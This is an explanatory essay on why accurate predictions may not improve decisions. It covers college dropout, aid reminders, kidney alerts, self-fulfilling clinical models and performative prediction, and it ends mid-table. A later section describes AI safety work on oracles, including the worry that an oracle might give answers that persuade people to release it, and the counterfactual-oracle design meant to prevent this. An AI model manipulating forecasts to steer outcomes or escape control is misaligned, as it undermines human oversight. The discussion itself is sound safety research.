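When tutoring a student costs 0.5, the three measurements rank in opposite orders for prediction and for action, and the perfect prediction is no more useful than having no information. Tutoring helps 30 of the 70 students who would leave, or about 0.43 of them, so the perfect prediction becomes useful only when the cost falls below that. At a cost of 0.1, tutoring is worthwhile even if many of the students won't benefit, but the perfect prediction is still only about half as valuable as either of the other measurements.

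The official in this example understands the causes of dropout perfectly, because Liu and colleagues assume that the decision-maker already knows how the states determine the outcome and what each action does to them. But the official lacks a diagnosis of each student. A randomised trial of tutoring wouldn't provide one, since it would measure only the average effect.

Colleges face the same choice when they decide what to measure. Midterm grades predict dropout well because they reflect everything that affects a student's work, including things a college can't change, such as the parents' education. A diagnostic calculus test predicts dropout less accurately but is a much better guide to who needs a calculus tutor.

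### The exception for a single decisive action

Liu and colleagues prove a result that holds for any number of yes-or-no states and any rule that determines a yes-or-no outcome from them. They call an action *sufficient* if it produces the good outcome for everyone, whatever combination of problems they have. An antibiotic that cured every case of an infection would be an example. If a sufficient action exists, no single measurement has a higher action value than a perfect prediction of the outcome. If none exists, but some action would help somebody, then some other measurement has a higher action value than the perfect prediction whenever an action costs less than a good outcome is worth.

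The proof starts with the action that does the most good among people heading for a bad outcome. Unless that action is sufficient, it fails for some of them, and the official pays for it anyway. A measurement that identified only the people the action would help would avoid that waste.

Even if the official can take several measurements, replacing the outcome prediction with another measurement normally gives a better set. Liu and colleagues describe an exception in which no student has both problems. A perfect prediction then identifies the students who will leave, and the pivotal measurement divides them into those who need calculus and those who, by elimination, need time. No other pair of measurements does better than this pair.

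The theorem is about whether a perfect prediction is the *best* thing to know, which is a demanding standard, and a prediction could miss it by very little. If acting on the prediction is worthwhile at all, the waste in the proof equals the cost of an action multiplied by the share of people who get it without benefiting. An action that worked for 99% of people heading for a bad outcome would waste almost nothing. The better measurement may also be impossible in practice, since it would be a test for who would respond to treatment. Medicine has a few such tests. Liu and colleagues mention the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, which points clearly to one treatment, although not every patient develops it.

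So the theorem is a reason to look for better measurements, but it doesn't show that predictions are useless. How much an overseer loses by relying on a prediction depends on how often the usual action fails and whether any action works at all, which are both empirical questions.

### Reminding the students least likely to apply

American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. The City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, sent randomly chosen students a series of texts and emails urging them to renew. The reminders raised the share who renewed by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

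Suppose the university could remind only half of its students. An intuitive rule is to remind the half least likely to renew on their own, since they have the most room to improve. Athey and colleagues used the 2017 data to estimate how well this rule would have worked. They trained a model on students who got no reminders to predict who would renew without one. Because reminders were assigned at random, they could estimate the effect of reminders on any group that a rule would select.

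| Who gets a reminder | Estimated share who renew by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% |
| The half least likely to renew | about 38.5% |
| A random half | about 40% |
| The half with the largest estimated effect | 41.2% |
| Everyone | about 43% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need help most was worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues call this rule "detrimental", but they found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone. The students least likely to renew benefited little from the reminders, which would have done more good if sent to other students. By subtraction, the half *most* likely to renew accounted for more than two thirds of the total gain.

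They attribute this to reminders being a weak push, which works best on students already close to renewing. Reminders also had less effect on students who had dropped out of college by the time the messages arrived. The students at highest risk of missing the deadline therefore benefited least, which is the opposite of what treating people in order of risk requires.

The best rule they found still used the prediction, along with the assumption that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing by the same factor. Under that assumption, a reminder that moves a student from 50% to 57% would move one at 5% only to 6.5%, and one at 95% only to 96.2%. Reminding the half of students whose predictions were closest to the middle would have achieved about three quarters of the full gain. The worst rule used the same forecast, and it took an experiment to find out which rule worked better.

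Of the three things that might have been missing, the one missing here was clearly causal knowledge. The reminder worked, and it was cheap enough that the university could have reminded everyone.

An institution might still want to put the people at greatest risk first. In New York, doing so would have lowered renewals by about 1.5 percentage points compared with choosing people at random. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept that this priority can reflect a reasonable view about who deserves help, but they want institutions to debate the trade-off openly (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

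### Kidney alerts that changed treatment but not deaths

Sometimes overseers act on a warning, and the people they are trying to help do no better. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is common among hospital patients, and many hospitals have electronic alerts for it. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of such alerts, six of them randomised trials, with 41,837 patients in total.

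These alerts are much simpler than an AI forecast. Nearly all of them apply a fixed rule to blood tests, such as whether creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has risen by at least 50% within a week. They also detect an injury that has already begun instead of predicting one. They are therefore weak evidence about forecasts, which might give doctors more time, but good evidence about what happens when doctors learn of a danger they may not be able to remove.

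In the 12 studies that reported deaths, 15.7% of patients died with alerts and 16.7% without. The risk ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues calculated that a 10% reduction in deaths was unlikely.

Doctors did respond to the alerts. Patients were 45% more likely to see a kidney specialist and 25% less likely to receive anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. Their injuries were 9% less likely to worsen, and 15% less likely in the studies where treatment advice came with the alert. The larger reduction with advice suggests that some doctors didn't know what to do, although the randomised trials alone are not enough to confirm that alerts slow the injury. Patients were also 16% more likely to have dialysis, and the studies don't show whether the extra dialysis helped.

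*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of an alert that included advice, covering 2,208 patients at a teaching hospital in Nanjing. Doctors in the alert group received a text message that recommended improving the patient's circulation, stopping unnecessary drugs that harm the kidneys, adjusting antibiotic doses and using dialysis if necessary. The message also gave a number to call for a specialist's opinion.

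The doctors took much of this advice. Within two days, 82.6% of patients in the alert group received new intravenous fluids, compared with 61.8% in the control group. Only 5.0% received anti-inflammatory painkillers within three days, compared with 11.0% in the control group. But the alert group's kidneys worked no better over the following week. Within 28 days, 35.6% of the alert group had died, compared with 34.0% of the control group, a difference that chance could explain. Li and colleagues also mention a 2021 trial in which death rates at non-teaching hospitals were higher with alerts than with usual care, so alerts may even be dangerous in some places.

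The doctors in Nanjing had time to give the extra treatment, so staff and money were not the main problem. The most likely explanation is that the treatment does little once the injury has started. But the doctors may also have been in the same position as the college official. They all received the same general advice, but kidney injury has many causes, and fluids that help a dehydrated patient can harm one whose heart is failing. If the advice helped some patients and hurt others, the average results would look much as they do. Doctors would then need better ways to diagnose the cause of each patient's injury, whereas under the first explanation they would need a better treatment.

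### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

It is harder to say what went wrong in Wisconsin, or whether anything did. In 2012 the state's education department launched a Dropout Early Warning System for pupils in grades 5 to 8. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system's predictions for about 215,000 pupils.

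The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Almost 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and less than 70% of the high-risk group. But its scores were poorly calibrated. Pupils graduated more often than their scores implied, and the error was larger for white pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, the typical score was about 0.35 for white pupils and 0.6 for others. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached these white pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate.

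To estimate whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a high-risk label. These pupils are almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off would be the label's effect. They estimated that labelling a pupil high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). An effect of that size would be about as large as the gap in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

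This method measures only the label's effect on pupils near the cut-off. Schools could also see the underlying score, and a sensible counsellor would have treated pupils with nearly equal scores alike, whatever their labels. The system as a whole could therefore have helped more than the comparison suggests. A broader test of whether the scores influenced graduation was also inconclusive.

Randomised trials of other early warning systems have also been discouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 Midwestern schools. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades, and the schools had struggled to implement it. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

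One possible explanation, which Perdomo and colleagues offer as a conjecture, is that Wisconsin's schools didn't know what to do with a high-risk label or couldn't afford to do it. The state offered school districts training and an action guide that recommended immediate attention for high-risk pupils. A label might then lead to counselling, tutoring or something else, depending on the school. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discretion in the Loop* that data on the help pupils later received are missing, so nobody can tell whether schools chose the wrong help, gave too little of it or had nothing that worked.

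Perdomo and colleagues mostly blame the lack of a remedy. They argue that finding pupils at risk is easy in Wisconsin, because dropout is concentrated in a few poor urban districts, with five schools accounting for 10% of the state's dropouts. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, then looked at the 11% of pupils each model scored lowest. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the other group. Suppose that extra help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate. Helping either group would then produce the same number of extra graduates, roughly 360 in each year group, so the full model's greater accuracy would not increase the number of graduates.

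That argument holds only if the help works equally well for both groups of pupils, and reminders in New York worked better for some people than for others. Perdomo and colleagues looked for differences between groups of pupils and found none, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule them out. Still, their argument shows that a school can improve its predictions without improving its results. We can't tell from the Wisconsin evidence which of the three missing pieces mattered most.

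### Warnings with advisers attached

Georgia State University had staff whose job was to act on its warnings. It led a randomised trial at 11 large public universities, with more than 10,000 students who had low incomes or whose parents had not been to college. Half of the students got a dedicated adviser, in addition to or instead of the usual advice. Each adviser was meant to have about 150 students, review their degree plans regularly and contact them when a data system raised an alert.

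*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports graduation rates after six years. At Georgia State, 68% of the students with dedicated advisers graduated, compared with 61% of the control group (964 students, p = 0.018). Across all 11 universities, the rate was 70% in both groups.

The success at Georgia State, one of 11 universities, is more likely a real effect than a fluke, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If the programme did nothing anywhere, there would still be about an 18% chance of a difference this large, in either direction, at one or more of the universities. But Georgia State was the only one to continue the programme for all six years, and its students with dedicated advisers were already ahead on grades and credits after four years.

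Almost all of the gain was among Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55% to 70%, while the rate for other students went from 68% to 69%. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students benefited more because they had more contact with advisers. That can't be the whole explanation, since Black students averaged 23 contacts and other students averaged 21.

The trial had no group with dedicated advisers but no alerts, so it can't show how much of the gain came from prediction. Part of the gain probably came from advisers having more time for each student. Georgia State had already cut the number of students per adviser from 700 to 300, and the trial halved that number.

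Schechtman and colleagues used records of 5,269 meetings to study what the advisers did with that time. They tested whether an adviser's choice of action was still linked to a student's later results after accounting for the administrative data available to an algorithm. If it was, the adviser may have known something that wasn't in the data. Five of the 20 kinds of action showed such a link, and those five made up about two thirds of the actions the advisers took.

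The test can't prove that the advisers chose well. A student who asks for help with next term's timetable probably intends to return anyway, which would produce the same link. But the advisers' notes make the interpretation plausible. One student needed classes close together because of a health condition. Another had stopped attending after failing to get the books. One wanted a break from maths, and the adviser argued against it because the student would have fallen behind. Circumstances like these are the hidden states of the actionability model, and the advisers learned about them by talking to students.

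An alert can be valuable even if it doesn't identify a remedy. In the example of the 160 students, suppose that a conversation costing 0.1 reveals what is wrong with a student. Talking to everyone would cost 16. The college could then keep all 60 students with a single problem by spending 30 on the right help, at 0.5 each, for a net gain of 14. If a perfect prediction told the college which 70 students would leave, it could talk only to them, and the net gain would rise to 23. The prediction, which had no value by itself, therefore adds 9 when the college follows it up with conversations. The theorem of Liu, Barocas and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because their official has to choose all the measurements in advance.

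Most of the other universities never had the full system. Eight kept each student's existing adviser and added a second one, which confused students and annoyed some existing advisers. A few had no working alerts for the first half of the programme, and at others advisers had to look up the alerts in a database themselves. Six lost advisers or other staff within two years, which pushed caseloads well above 150. At four, between a third and a half of students had not met their new adviser in person by the end of the second year. All ten stopped after three years, and the pandemic disrupted what followed.

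Staff and organisation are therefore most likely what is missing, but small caseloads may not be enough. The University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising*, an interim summary from autumn 2019, reported significant gains at three universities, all of which had kept to 150 students per adviser. By the sixth year, only Georgia State had a significant gain in graduation. Its advisers had not contacted students more often than advisers elsewhere. Rossman and colleagues attribute its success to better alerts and to better support once an adviser had found out what students needed.

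## Accurate predictions that change the outcomes they predict

If an alert leads doctors to save a patient, the prediction behind it turns out wrong. The model learned from records made before anyone acted on its predictions, and acting on them changes the practice those records describe. Its accuracy can then fall because the predictions help people, or rise because they harm them.

### The treatment policy inside a prediction

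An outcome prediction averages over the treatments that similar patients received. If chance alone decided which of the patients with the same recorded facts got a treatment, then

predicted risk = (share treated × risk with treatment) + (share untreated × risk without treatment)

The predicted risk depends on how many patients received each treatment under the old policy. Suppose 95% of pneumonia patients with asthma used to go straight to intensive care, where 5% of them died, and 30% of the asthma patients who didn't go died. The predicted risk for pneumonia patients with asthma is 6.25%, which is correct as long as the hospital keeps treating them the same way. If it starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, their risk becomes 30%.

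The pneumonia models mentioned in the psychiatrists' dispute posed this danger. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another program, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the team assumed that the network had learned this too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not find out what else the network had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead.

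Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on the records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. It too rated asthma patients as safer, along with those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. The model's accuracy can't confirm this medical judgement, because the model would be just as accurate if asthma really did protect people.

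In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) pointed out that the same model could be right for an insurer and wrong for a hospital. An insurer needs to know the risk under usual care to decide how much money to set aside, and its budget doesn't change that care, whereas a hospital's decisions about whom to admit do change it.

Adding a patient's current treatment as an input to the model can fail to remove the old policy's effect on its predictions. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry for the drugs to "no" lowers the figure to 8%, although stopping the drugs is very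 unlikely to make her safer. The figure probably falls because doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include.

Training a model only on untreated patients, or only on treated ones, has the same problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung machine. All 58 used data only from patients who had been on the machine, yet 11 were meant to help doctors decide who should go on it.

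Treatment that begins after the prediction is easier to overlook. QRISK3, a version of the British cardiovascular model, does not account for statins that people started taking during follow-up. Someone's score may therefore be low partly because similar people went on to take statins, so a low score is a poor reason to withhold them. Estimating a patient's risk under a treatment that a doctor is considering requires causal methods.

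### Harm that raises the AUC

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients without any loss of discrimination, as measured by AUC. They call a model *harmful* if some group of patients fares worse when doctors follow it than under the old treatment policy, and *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors follow it.

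Their motivating example is a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it would help most.

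As an invented example, suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive for six months, and the model predicts exactly those figures. The centre then starts treating only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60%. Radiotherapy doesn't help patients with slow tumours, but without it only 30% of patients with fast tumours survive for six months.

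| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUCs can be checked by pairing a random survivor with a random patient who died. Under the old policy, the survivor has a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one in 36% of pairs. Another 48% are ties, which count half, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, the figures are 49% and 42%, so the AUC is 0.70. The ranking looks better because all 20 extra deaths are among patients the model had already ranked lower.

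Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show a general result for two groups of patients and a treatment that either everyone or no one used to get. Doctors then follow the model and treat only one group. If they treat the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment helps both groups, the model is bound to be self-fulfilling, regardless of how accurate it was beforehand.

The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart, so whether a rise means harm or benefit depends on which group's treatment changed. If treatment changed for the group with the worse outlook, that group's outcomes must have got worse. If it changed for the group with the better outlook, that group's outcomes must have improved.

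| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The bottom row shows the most familiar use of a risk model, offering a new treatment to the people in most danger. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients died before a new drug halved deaths in the high-risk group. Total deaths fall from 50 to 30, but the AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60. A committee that saw only the AUCs would keep the cancer model and withdraw this one.

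Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared in simulations with moderate treatment effects, so they don't require unusual drugs or diseases. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 in these simulations. Doctors do sometimes treat patients with a poor outlook less aggressively. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare such patients futile treatment, as an example of this practice, though not as an example of harm.

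The table is hard to apply to a real hospital because doctors already treat some patients and not others, and because the AUC also changes when the mix of patients changes. The paper recommends the table only for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, if a hospital adopted the model without testing it properly.

### What lasting calibration implies

A calibration check would have exposed the cancer model's problem, because patients with a predicted survival of 50% would have survived only 30% of the time. But good calibration isn't necessarily reassuring. In a second theorem, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated once doctors follow it, then in each group either the treatment stayed the same or the choice of treatment makes no difference to the predicted outcome.

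The reason is short. For each group,

change in outcome rate = change in share treated × effect of the treatment

If the model is calibrated both times, the outcome rate equals the same predicted probability each time, so the change is zero. One of the two factors on the right must then be zero.

The proof relies on each group having its own predicted probability. Most models use many facts about a patient, so different kinds of patients can share a prediction. Suppose that acting on the model lowers the risk of half the patients predicted at 40% by 10 percentage points and raises it by 10 points for the other half. The observed rate is still 40%, so the model stays calibrated even though using it changed every patient's risk. If a model like this stays calibrated, then either using it changed no one's risk or the increases and decreases cancelled out at each level of predicted risk.

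A model that stays calibrated can still improve decisions, so van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues go too far in calling such a model "useless for decision-making". In their own example, the cancer centre could reverse its rule and give radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours. Survival would stay at 70% and 50%, and the model would stay perfectly calibrated. But 100 patients would avoid the side effects of a treatment that did not help them, which is what the centre wanted, and the centre would save money. The Medicare model for joint replacement would be useful in the same way if it prevented painful operations without changing who died.

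The theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts, but a treatment usually has other effects. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) themselves say that a trial of a model could show fewer side effects as well as better survival, and that it should consider how patients weigh the two.

Some predictions aren't meant to change the outcome. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) gives the example of families in palliative care who want to know what to expect. A model that stays calibrated gives them what they need. But if a hospital bought a model to prevent deaths, lasting calibration suggests that the model hasn't prevented any, or that it has caused as many as it prevented.

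### Monitoring a system by its accuracy

Overseers commonly check a system's accuracy after it goes into use, and treat a decline as a fault. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) examine this in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, using a model that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. Doctors can book a follow-up appointment for patients the model flags. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would return without an appointment, and appointments prevent half of these readmissions, only 20 return and the share of correct flags drops from 40% to 20%. By this measure, 80% of the model's flags are now false alarms, although its predictions are as good as before and the appointments they prompted kept 20 people out of hospital.

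Stable accuracy is also ambiguous, since it may simply result from nobody following the model's recommendations. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that clinicians may modify a model's recommendations, and that hospitals may not carry out what the clinicians decide. The same model with the same threshold can therefore lead to different outcomes in different hospitals.

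The most worrying errors are those that no later observation can reveal. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical article, calls them "errors without error signals" and gives the example of a patient in a coma. Doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The prediction would have looked correct even if the patient could have recovered. If doctors always withdraw support after such a prediction, their records will contain no patient who recovered despite it. Whether this patient would otherwise have lived is a counterfactual question, which belongs to Pearl's level of imagining.

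In other cases, the prediction changes only the measurement. The article describes police who send extra patrols to places where a computer predicts a lot of crime. The patrols record offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so the recorded crime rate rises as predicted, even if people there behave as before.

An overseer has to look at what happens to people to find out whether a system helps them. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues found that guidance from American and European medical regulators still concentrated on predictive performance. They suggest also tracking patients' outcomes and changes in treatment. But comparing outcomes before and after a hospital starts using a model is unreliable, because its death rate can change for many other reasons. They recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compares the two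 groups' patients. The Taiwanese ECG trial compared death rates with and without alerts, so its result doesn't depend on whether the predictions stayed accurate.

### Retraining and stable predictions

Engineers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent data. The result depends on how people act on the new predictions.

Suppose the cancer centre retrains its model after withdrawing radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours. The model now predicts 30% survival for them instead of 50%. They are still below the treatment threshold, so they still don't receive radiotherapy and die at the same rate, and further retraining changes nothing. The model is now perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70. Miscalibration had been the only warning sign, and retraining removed it without reducing the harm.

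The model used to prescribe the drug for high-risk patients is helpful, but its predictions never settle under retraining, whereas the harmful model's settle at once. Suppose doctors give the drug to anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so the patients get the drug and only 20% die. A retrained model predicts 20%, so doctors stop giving the drug and 40% die again. The predictions alternate between 40% and 20% for as long as engineers keep retraining the model.

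Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high chance of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, a model's error is its average loss on a fixed set of cases. In the performative setting, the cases depend on the model. If θ stands for the model and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using it, its *performative risk* is

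PR(θ) = average loss of θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues note that D(θ) is an interventional distribution, the one that would result from do(θ). A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the cases that this one brings about, so retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model's risk is measured on the cases that it would itself bring about.

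One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it makes the chance of heads exactly 75%, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% is an exaggeration, since it raises the chance of heads to only 76.7%, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. Exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A forecaster graded on squared error would therefore score better by exaggerating than by being calibrated.

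Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model that is close to optimal if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the cases. A treatment threshold violates the second condition, because lowering a prediction from 31% to 29% can take away a patient's drug.

Stable models can also be very bad. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which repeated retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk of any possible model. The case is artificial, and the same stable model would have predicted perfectly if the loss had been ordinary squared error. But it shows that retraining is not guaranteed to improve a model in general.

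Even an optimal model may be bad for people, because the loss usually measures prediction error rather than welfare. In the cancer example, predicting 30% survival for fast tumours gives an average squared error of 0.21 in that group. To keep these patients on radiotherapy, the model would have to predict more than 60% survival even though only half would survive on the treatment, which gives an error of more than 0.26. The harmful prediction is therefore both stable and optimal, because deaths are easier to predict when 70% of patients die than when 50% do.

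### Forecasts that the public reads

A published forecast can change the outcome without a doctor or bank acting on it. Miller and colleagues give election forecasts as an example, because people may not bother to vote if they expect a large margin.

Suppose an epidemic would kill 1,000 people if nobody published a forecast, but publishing one makes people more careful and prevents one death for every two it predicts. Deaths then equal 1,000 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 667 deaths is stable, meaning that it is still accurate after people respond to it. A forecast of 1,000 leads to only 500 deaths, so it looks badly wrong, but it saves 167 more lives than the accurate forecast.

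That doesn't justify publishing whatever number has the best effect. In this example, a forecast of 2,000 would prevent every death, but it would be a lie, and people who found out might ignore the next warning. It is more honest to publish 1,000 as the number of deaths to expect if nobody changes their behaviour. Readers can then understand why the final count is lower. The forecast is hard to check, though, because people did change their behaviour.

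Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if people believed it. If a widely trusted forecaster predicts a run on a bank, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause one. If the same forecaster predicts that the bank will be fine, it may well be. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that avoids the run.

An AI system that took account of its own influence could exploit this freedom. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports simulations of a model that treats its own prediction as one of the influences on the outcome. This sometimes made the model much more accurate. But the researchers could also make the same model steer towards an outcome they had picked by changing only the rule for choosing a prediction.

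### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. If its reward depends on its answers coming true, it has a reason to give self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that a very capable oracle might find an answer that persuades people to release it. They propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

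The oracle first produces an answer. Then, with some small probability, an *erasure* occurs, which means that no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close it was. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. With squared error as the measure of closeness,

reward = −(outcome − answer)² if an erasure occurs, and 0 otherwise

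The oracle's answer affects its reward only when nobody reads it, and an unread answer can't influence the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by predicting the average outcome when its answer stays hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this with a causal graph in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by changing that state.

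Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. In training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. Someone who checked only the published forecasts would conclude that the oracle was unreliable, although it correctly predicted what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts.

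That is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent what is predicted. In the epidemic example, a counterfactual oracle would predict 1,000 deaths. It would have no incentive to say 667 to be right, or 2,000 to frighten people.

The design has two drawbacks. Erasures must really happen, so the authorities would sometimes face an epidemic without the warning. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if one answer in 100 stays hidden, it gets feedback on only one forecast in 100. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. That avoids withholding real warnings, but the answers are then only as accurate as the system's model of how people behave when they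 haven't seen the answers.

People must also do without an erased answer. If they put the same question to a second oracle instead, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn, the first may predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Any other substitute, such as a panel of human experts, could cause the same problem. A day without an answer would also become less like ordinary life as a government relied more on its oracle.

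A counterfactual oracle removes the forecast's influence on the outcome, but it still predicts only an outcome. A health minister who learns that 1,000 people would die if nobody read the forecast doesn't learn whether closing schools would save more of them than handing out masks. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it. Otherwise the automatic system has no result to grade the answer against.

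## How to predict what an action would do

To choose between closing schools and handing out masks, the health minister needs a separate forecast for each option. A doctor choosing between two treatments likewise needs a prediction of the patient's outcome under each. Researchers can make such predictions from trials, ordinary records or both, but first they have to decide which risk to predict.

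### Which risk to predict

A patient who asks about their chances of survival can get several correct answers. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show this with the records of 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they estimated:

- a 59–62% risk of dying within ten years if nobody received a transplant
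- a 43% risk of dying within ten years if transplants stayed as available as they had been
- a 34% risk of dying within ten years without having received a transplant
- a 5% chance of being alive after ten years without having received one

The first figure is the untreated risk, and the second is the risk under usual care. The third would interest a patient on the waiting list, and the fourth would interest a hospital planning how many dialysis machines to buy. Only the first helps a doctor decide whether a transplant is worthwhile, and the doctor must compare it with the risk after a transplant. The other three depend on how hospitals allocated kidneys, so they become wrong if the allocation changes.

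This choice is often unclear in published models. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. The developers of five models stopped following patients when they received a transplant, which implicitly targets the risk without a transplant, but none explained this. The developers of another five didn't report how they handled transplants.

Usual-care risk differs from untreated risk because some patients start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome, as people in the QRISK3 data did with statins. This is called *treatment drop-in*. Someone who knows how many patients took a drug and how well it works can calculate the untreated risk from the observed risk. If 40% of a group immediately start a drug that cuts risk by a quarter, an observed risk of 9% means an untreated risk of 10%. This calculation assumes that the patients who took the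 drug would otherwise have had the same risk as the rest, but doctors rarely choose whom to treat at random. Sperrin and colleagues discuss a more careful method for statins, which records when each person started the drug and takes its effect from trials.

### Comparing similar patients

Suppose 100 patients took a drug and 100 didn't. Doctors gave it mostly to severe cases.

| | Treated patients | Deaths among them | Untreated patients | Deaths among them |
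|---|---|---|---|---|
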